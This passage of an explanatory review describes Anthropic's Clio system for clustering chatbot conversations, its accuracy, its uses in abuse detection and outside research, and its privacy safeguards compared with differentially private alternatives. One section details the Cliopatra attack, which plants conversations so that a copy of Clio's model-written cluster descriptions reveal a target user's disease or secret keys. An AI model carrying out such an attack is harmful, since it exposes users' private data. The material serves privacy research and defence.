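An embedding model then converts the answer to one open question into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors. The groups depend on which question the analyst chooses. If the analyst had asked about the user's prompting style, this conversation might have joined others in which people asked for repeated revisions. Tamkin and colleagues say there can be many thousands of clusters, but they don't publish the exact number because it would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

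Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, reads 100 summaries and writes a name and a two-sentence description. Fifty of the summaries are random members of the cluster, and fifty are the summaries closest to its centre that belong to other clusters. If the cluster is about disputes over rental deposits and the nearby summaries from other clusters are about understanding tenancy agreements, "Help with renting" would fit both sets, so Claude should prefer something like "Write letters disputing deductions from rental deposits". Another prompt then checks the name and description for private information.

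Sampling members at random avoids the mistake of describing only the middle of a cluster, though even fifty summaries can miss a small group.

### The hierarchy

Thousands of clusters are too many to read as a list, so Clio sorts them into broader ones, one level at a time:

1. K-means divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, using embeddings of their names and descriptions. This keeps each prompt short enough for Claude.
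2. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that it neither repeats nor misses themes that cross the border.
3. Claude merges similar proposals from different neighbourhoods.
4. Claude assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, in case their order influences the choice.
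5. Claude renames each category to match the clusters it received.

The number of clusters should shrink by the same factor at each level:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$, and $L$ is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is $(10/1{,}000)^{1/2} = 0.1$, so the middle level should have about 100 clusters. Claude can deviate from this target by up to 50%.

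The deposit letters might end up under "Help tenants with housing problems", which might belong to "Provide legal guidance and draft documents". Claude builds these upper levels from the names and descriptions below them, without going back to the conversations, so a misleading name at the bottom can distort the categories above it. Tamkin and colleagues also tried standard algorithms for hierarchical clustering and got worse results.

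### Cost and open versions

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Of this, $45.00 is for reading every conversation and answering one question about it, $3.75 is for naming the clusters, and $0.06 is for building the hierarchy.

The estimated cost of naming clusters looks too low. It is based on about 1,000 input tokens per cluster, but 100 summaries at the assumed length of 100 tokens would take 10,000. Correcting this would raise the total to about $76, still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

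The paper includes the prompts, and other developers have built their own versions. In *Show HN*, Phylliida (2025) announced a replication that runs on local models, and used it with Qwen 3 8B on about 400,000 conversations. *Kura* is an open-source library modelled on Clio for companies to analyse their own chat logs. Clio's accuracy figures don't apply to these tools, because accuracy depends on the models and prompts.

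### How accurate the clusters are

The main test of Clio used 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each one and write conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. It then received the list and assigned each cluster to a category. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing.

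Accuracy varied little between languages, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful topics, which also made the test conversations worse.

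Because Clio received the 20 categories, the test doesn't measure how well it creates top-level categories itself. When it created its own from the same data, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The synthetic conversations are also easier to categorize than real ones, since each was written to fit a single topic.

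The checks on real conversations are therefore important. Roughly half of these conversations came from ordinary Claude use, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the rest.

| What people checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 conversation summaries | 96% accurate |
| Titles of 183 clusters | 99% accurate for ordinary conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| 5,904 assignments of conversations to those clusters | About 3% did not clearly belong |
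| Titles of 183 higher-level clusters | 97% accurate |
| Concern scores for 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores |

Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some of the requests in a long conversation, though Claude tended to keep the more harmful ones.

These results are good, though the standard was fairly lenient. A conversation can belong under a cluster's title without supporting everything in its description, and the tests of COMPREHEND's summaries suggest that supporting the full description is much harder. The cluster results also apply only to facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing them for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original study did not test.

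### What Anthropic has used it for

Clio's first published use was a survey of a million conversations from one week in October 2024. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of them, and writing, research and education were also common. The survey also included thousands of narrower uses, such as interpreting dreams and running a fantasy role-playing game. In a separate sample of about 2.3 million, conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to concern elderly care. But several clusters can describe the same activity, so there may have been other clusters on elderly care with a different mix of languages.

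The two samples also treated long conversations differently. For the survey, Anthropic sampled conversations directly, so each had the same chance of being included. For the comparison of languages, it sampled Claude's replies and then removed duplicates, so a conversation with twenty replies was much more likely to be included than one with a single reply.

Anthropic also uses a version of Clio to find abuse. This version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a few authorized employees can trace its results to individual accounts. In one case, it grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Clio can find such groups even when the wording varies too much for a text-matching search. Anthropic does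 not ban accounts on the basis of a cluster alone.

Clusters can also reveal where another safety system fails. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude give each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats Claude's score as the truth, so a person still has to examine the disagreements and decide which system was wrong.

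Finally, Anthropic has used Clio to look for problems nobody had predicted, including after it released a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. For the elections, Claude first answered a yes-or-no question about whether each conversation concerned US politics, and Clio then clustered only those that did. Clio is less suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports patterns across many conversations.

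### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Until 2026, only Anthropic could choose the questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups wrote their own facets. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford groups used ordinary Claude conversations, while METR used sessions with the programming tool Claude Code from a period that included a model release.

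The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but often useful, because it made people clarify what they wanted.

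According to the Oxford group's early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers significantly more time than older ones.

All of these findings rely on Claude's judgments, but the evidence for those judgments differs. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. It also compared estimates of this kind with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated, which gives the estimates some independent support. In the Oxford study, Claude judged both its own behaviour and the user's feelings from the same text. If Claude tends to rate users as pleased when its reply is warm, the two judgments will be correlated even if the users weren't pleased.

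The groups could not read any Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from people who received free chatbot access in return for sharing them. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude data does, and some questions that did well on it produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all results for one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected the wording had made the descriptions misleading.

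### Four ways to misread a cluster

In August 2026, Anthropic published its guidance on reading the results. The most serious problem comes from questions that force an answer. Suppose a researcher asks, "What did the assistant do wrong?" about every conversation. Even if the assistant handled a letter to a landlord well, Claude has to name a fault, so it answers that the assistant gave legal advice without recommending a lawyer. K-means groups this answer with similar complaints in a cluster named "Gave uncredentialed legal advice". Every other conversation also ends up in a cluster about some fault, so the results would suggest that Claude always does something wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations with a problem before clustering them.

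Cluster names also tend to overstate harm. The naming prompts include an instruction to describe harmful topics specifically, and those for the higher levels include a slight preference for categories that clearly describe harm. This helps safety staff notice real abuse, but it also makes minor issues sound serious. For example, Claude may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The name may then fit the worst conversations in the cluster better than the typical ones.

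Cluster sizes are unreliable because two runs on the same data divide it differently. Suppose 600 out of 10,000 conversations concern rental deposits. One run might put them all in one cluster. In another run, Claude might describe some as recovering a deposit and others as disputing a deduction, and k-means might split them into clusters of 350 and 250. Someone comparing the largest deposit cluster in each run would think the topic had fallen from 6% to 3.5% of conversations. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

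Fourth, each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The conversation about the deposit would not count towards cooking. Topics that people often raise as an afterthought will therefore look rarer than they are.

### Measuring prevalence with fixed categories

To find out how common something is, Anthropic recommends asking a question with fixed answers and counting the answers. Clusters can then show what each category contains. A question such as "Does the user ask for help with a rental dispute?" has the same meaning in every run, however k-means divides the data. The conversation about the deposit could also count under both renting and cooking.

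Fixed categories still need testing, especially for rare behaviour. Suppose the true share of conversations with some behaviour is *p*. A classifier says yes to a share *s* of these and to a share *f* of all the others. The measured share is then

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If *p* is 2%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 3%, the classifier reports 1.8% + 2.9%, or about 4.7%, more than double the true rate. Researchers can correct the reported rate *m* with *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) if they have estimated *s* and *f* from conversations labelled by people. No similar correction exists for open-ended clusters, because their boundaries change from run to run.

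For a 2025 study of about 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic researchers tested fixed categories on WildChat conversations they had labelled by hand, and revised the definitions until Claude agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That may be enough for common categories, but for a behaviour found in 2% of conversations, false positives could still outnumber real cases.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of whether using Claude disempowers people, combines the two approaches. Its researchers clustered summaries of user-rated conversations to help decide which categories to define. They then screened 1,499,397 interactions from December 2025 and sent 110,233 (7.35%) to the detailed classifiers. They used cluster summaries to illustrate the results.

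### Classifier-based studies of ChatGPT

OpenAI relied on fixed categories from the start. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model sort messages into 24 topics, which they combined into broader groups. With other prompts, the model classified messages by whether they were work-related and whether the user was asking for information, having ChatGPT do something or expressing a feeling. It classified one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context. A conversation that moved from deposits to cooking would count toward both topics.

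Three groups of topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of use. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to 73% a year later. A trend like this is hard to measure with Clio, because new clusters would form each month. But researchers who sort messages into a list of 24 topics can't discover a use that the list leaves out.

Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while app development alone made up over 10% of the Claude conversations in Clio's first survey. The figures aren't directly comparable because one study counted messages and the other counted conversations, though ChatGPT and Claude probably attract different users too.

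OpenAI turned the study into a regular publication, Signals, in February 2026. The October update of *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI says the data probably understate business and technical use because they exclude business accounts and the programming tool Codex.

Other researchers have applied the same categories elsewhere, and their results depend heavily on the definitions and the sample. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. Most were work-related, and in most the user wanted ChatGPT to do something. In OpenAI's sample, most messages were unrelated to work, and asking was the most common intent. WildChat's users are unusual, which may explain much of the difference. Ma and Gero's team also counted academic and other productivity-oriented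 requests as work.

Taxonomies also differ in how many labels they allow per conversation. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) uses a taxonomy that can assign several functions to a conversation. In its WildChat sample, 77% of conversations involved generating content, 35% analysing information and 34% retrieving it. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they aren't comparable with shares from a system that allows only one label per conversation.

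Categories can come partly from the data. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, merged categories that TnT-LLM had drafted from WildChat with others from product managers. A language model then classified one random prompt from each conversation. WildChat represented Claude's users poorly in the pilot, which makes it an odd source for a workplace product, so the managers' categories were probably needed to fill the gaps.

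*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what fixed categories hide. It applies both OpenAI's topic list and a clustering method to 202,590 conversations, the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category covers both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. Clustering each country's conversations separately revealed health questions in India and Brazil, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan.

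Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used a classifier from Anthropic that separates coursework from work. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. The participants were people who do paid online tasks, and many were students, so these shares do not describe the four countries as a whole. However, the researchers had the conversations themselves, so they could check a cluster's description by reading examples from it.

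## Privacy of published cluster summaries

Clio's cluster descriptions come from real conversations, so a description could reveal something about a particular person even though readers never see the conversations. The risk grew in August 2026, when Anthropic publicly released the cluster data from its pilot with outside researchers.

### What has to stay private

Anthropic names four kinds of disclosure that its published clusters must prevent:

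| What a reader could learn about | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's use of Claude | A named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude |
| A sensitive attribute | A particular person has a serious illness, even if no description states it |
| A small group | Something sensitive about the members of one local congregation |
| An organization | A recognizable company's unannounced product plans |

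A cluster summary can disclose private information about a small group as well as about one person. If readers could narrow a cluster's users to twenty real people, this would be much worse for a cluster about ending a relationship than for one about swimming. Facts about very large groups don't count as disclosures, so it is fine for readers to learn that some Claude users are looking for jobs.

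Readers can sometimes work out a number that Clio has withheld. For example, if 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures.

### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to give a formal guarantee for a system that publishes free text. They relied on four safeguards instead:

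1. When Claude summarizes a conversation, the prompt tells it to leave out names, other proper nouns and anything else that identifies someone.
2. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. When Claude describes a cluster, it should again leave out private information.
4. Claude rates each description from 1 (identifies one person or a few) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2. A rating of 3 means that the description might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

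In the invented conversation about a rental deposit, Claude should leave the name of the landlord, Mr Hughes, out of the summary at the first layer. If Claude included it by mistake, a description of many deposit disputes would still not need to mention him.

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues applied the rating prompt to the data from 5,000 conversations at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the conversation summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

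This is a good result for ordinary conversations, but the sample of clusters was probably small. With about 100 conversations per cluster, the figure used in the paper's cost estimate, there would be only 50 descriptions. Finding no problems in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true problem rate of up to about 6%.

The result also depends on the rating prompt, which produced correct ratings for 98% of 1,237 test descriptions. Roughly half of these contained private details that the team had invented, such as names, addresses and financial information. The test doesn't show whether the prompt also works on descriptions that could identify someone through a combination of ordinary facts.

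### Names that models miss

The first layer works only if the model recognizes names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles "adamite", a mineral. They put the names in short texts that could be about either a person or a thing.

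The 12 models in the study missed between 13% and 41% of these names, though all but one found at least 96% of popular American first names. Human volunteers also found the texts hard, recognizing only about two-thirds of a selection of names that models often missed.

Pham and colleagues then ran Clio's published summarizing prompt on Claude models. On average, 3.9% of the summaries contained the unusual name. The share rose to 18.2% when the user had asked the chatbot to leave the name unchanged, apparently because the summarizing model sometimes followed that request too. Popular names appeared in 7.6% of summaries with or without the request, and most of them were names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places.

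These are rates for conversation summaries, which Clio doesn't publish. A name would be published only if it also appeared in the description of a whole cluster and that description passed the rating prompt. When Pham and colleagues applied that prompt to the summaries that leaked a name because of the user's request, the average rating was 2.3, low enough for removal. But in about 10% of these cases, the rating was no lower than without the name.

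The published prompt for describing clusters doesn't tell Claude to omit private information, although the paper says it does. The instruction could be in the prompt's slot for extra requirements.

### Summaries that quote their members

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether traceable strings leak when a system describes clusters by quoting from them. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. The system grouped the conversations with k-means and published example texts from each cluster. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their summaries.

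Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text matching the patterns of email addresses, phone numbers, postcodes and the planted strings. No planted strings remained, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

The test was easy because the defence already had the patterns of the planted strings. It would miss a person described in words, such as the only dentist in a named village. Mehta also did not test the two measures separately. The minimum size probably contributed little, since a system that quotes one member can expose that person however large the cluster is. Clio prompts Claude for a description instead of quotations, so the 96% leak rate doesn't apply to it.

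### An attack with planted conversations

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the system. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack in which someone adds their own conversations to the data to expose another user. They ran it on a local copy of Clio, without using the live system or real users' data. Kairouz also co-developed Urania, a rival system with formal privacy guarantees.

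The attacker wants to know which disease a particular person discussed with the chatbot. The attack assumes that:

- the person's conversation is in the data that Clio analyses;
- the attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of the 47 possible diseases;
- the attacker knows which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size;
- the attacker can create accounts, add conversations and read the published descriptions.

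Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 synthetic medical conversations and attacked them one at a time, placing each among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker could either guess the disease every time or answer only when a description appeared to reveal it. An attacker who guessed from the known facts alone, without Clio, was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct when always guessing | Share of targets with a confident answer | Confident answers that were correct |
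|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, for which nobody had tuned Clio's prompts. The figure for Claude, which Clio uses, is 17%. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets with a confident answer fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% represents only two people, so the attack can work at that scale, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often it does.

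The first layer, Claude's summaries, failed to remove the disease in 49% of the medical conversations and the person's gender in 53%. The prompt lists names and locations among the things to omit, but not illnesses. The attack also recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 synthetic programming requests, and Claude's summaries had left the key out in the other 44.

The rating prompt removed none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave 58% of them the top rating. The scale produces these ratings because thousands of people may share an age, a gender and a few symptoms, so the description looks anonymous on its own. The attacker, however, knows whose conversation the cluster was meant to capture.

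### Why a minimum size can fail

A minimum cluster size of 50 conversations protects a person if the other 49 come from strangers. If one party wrote all 49, the cluster still meets the minimum, but that party can attribute anything in the summary that it didn't write to the one remaining person. Also requiring a minimum number of accounts makes this more work, but one party can own many accounts.

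Damien Desfontaines, in *Research highlight*, points out that researchers have known for decades that active attackers can defeat k-anonymity, the principle of hiding each person in a group of at least *k* people. The new part of the attack is getting a language model to include one person's details in the cluster's description.

### Anthropic's audit and threat model

Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave the clusters and its threat model to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They could not reidentify any user or find any violation of the threat model.

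The specialists linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the specialists' linking method on future releases. Its staff also read every cluster description before sharing it.

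The threat model assumes a capable attacker. This person has all the published data, knows the method and the study's questions, can use any public information, and has the best available AI models. But the attacker works only from what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic considered planted conversations and judged them possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", for these reasons:

- It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking.
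- The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic.
- They would have to form a cluster tight enough to pass the minimum sizes.
- The resulting description would have to get past automated and human review.

Anthropic also considered a malicious researcher. Outside researchers don't run the system themselves, and Anthropic reviews their questions and tries them on WildChat first.

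### The reply, and how much sampling helps

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was considering several mitigations, including better filtering and tighter access. Annamalai's team doubts that these will be enough without a formal guarantee. They also argue that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out their attack, because neither the audit nor the threat model covered outside researchers, or people they know, who know about the study and plant conversations. They say Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and that malicious actors already do this routinely.

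The audit is evidence only about people who read the data, because the specialists examined finished clusters, when it was too late to plant anything. Human review may not stop the attack either. With Claude models, a version of the attack designed to produce innocent-looking descriptions gave confident answers for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the ordinary version.

Random sampling is a better defence. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million (an invented figure), so each has a 1 in 400 chance of inclusion. An attacker would need to send about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, which seems feasible for a determined group. But the attacker can't improve the target conversation's own 1 in 400 chance of inclusion. If the attack worked on 2% of included targets, it would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts.

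A person who discussed the same illness in many conversations would be at greater risk, and a better attack might succeed more often. The estimate therefore supports Anthropic's view that the attack is a poor way to expose a specific person, but it does not guarantee that every user is safe.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a system publishes. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomized system *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*,

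$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a published description has a 1% chance of mentioning lupus when a certain patient's conversation is left out of the data. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including the conversation can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. If ε is 5, the limit is 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

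The inequality holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if the attacker wrote all the other conversations, because those conversations are in both datasets. A minimum cluster size does not provide this protection.

### How Urania applies it

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system like Clio that satisfies this definition. It first summarizes each conversation and converts the summary into an embedding, as Clio does. The later steps are different:

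1. A private version of k-means adds noise when it calculates the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that appear too small.
3. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
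4. A language model writes the description from those keywords alone.

Suppose one conversation in a cluster has the keyword "lupus" and 60 have "diet". With an ε of 1 for this step, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. "Diet" will almost certainly stay near the top, while the noisy count for "lupus" reveals very little about whether that one conversation was in the cluster. The final model can't leak a conversation's wording, even if someone manipulates it, because it never receives the conversation.

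The ε values of the separate steps add up to the system's total. The guarantee covers the published descriptions, but not the company's own access to the data. It also applies per conversation rather than per person, so the ε for someone who contributes ten conversations is ten times as large.

### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The ε totals below include the amounts used for cluster sizes and for choosing the keyword list.

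| Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Most of the loss of topics comes from the noise, since Urania found 91% of them without it. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. An ε of 17 kept most topics, but its formal limit allows one conversation to make an outcome up to 24 million times more likely.

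The descriptions also became vaguer. For a conversation where a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio's label was "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because its list had no suitable keyword.

A language model that compared the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems' descriptions averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more sensitive to the loss of detail than the model was.

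The evidence that Urania leaks less in practice is mixed. Liu and colleagues' own test measured how well a detector could determine from the descriptions whether the data included one sensitive conversation. The detector's AUC was 0.58 for the simplified Clio and 0.53 for Urania, where 0.5 is chance. With 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be due to luck.

The planted-conversation attack gives clearer results. With Claude models, 100% of its confident answers were correct against Clio, but only 48% were correct against Urania with an ε of 25. An ε this large gives almost no formal protection, so the practical benefit came from noise that sometimes made Urania name the wrong disease. With an ε of 50, 65% of confident answers against Urania were correct with Claude and 100% with Qwen.

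Newer systems are designed to remove some of these limits. The system in Razeghi's *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) protects all of a user's records together by capping that user's total contribution. It measures concepts from a list fixed in advance, which makes results comparable between studies but prevents it from discovering uses that are not on the list. *CALLIOPE* (2026) is still designed to discover topics under differential privacy, but it does not use embeddings.

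### What evidence would decide between them

Whether to use differential privacy depends partly on who can read the results. Desfontaines wrote before the August release that Clio might not need it in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason no longer applies to the pilot's clusters, which are now public.

An outside team could test the layered approach directly by planting conversations in a full copy of Clio and trying to recover information about volunteers. The copy should have realistic traffic, sampling, account minimums and human reviewers who don't know about the attack. Some attackers should know the study's questions and dates, as a dishonest research partner might. If they still recovered almost nothing after sending millions of conversations, the case for layered safeguards would be much stronger. Repeated success against even a few volunteers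 would be a good reason to require formal guarantees for public releases.

The case for formal guarantees depends on whether the results remain useful. Results for fixed categories already lose little accuracy. If each person counts once, an ε of 1 changes a count by one or two people, which makes no difference to a percentage based on 250,000. For free-text descriptions, the most useful test would be on much larger clusters. The simplified Clio's clusters averaged about 150 conversations, and the noise in keyword counts does not grow with the cluster, so it should matter far less in clusters of several thousand. Researchers could then have people judge whether the private descriptions still answer the same questions as the originals.
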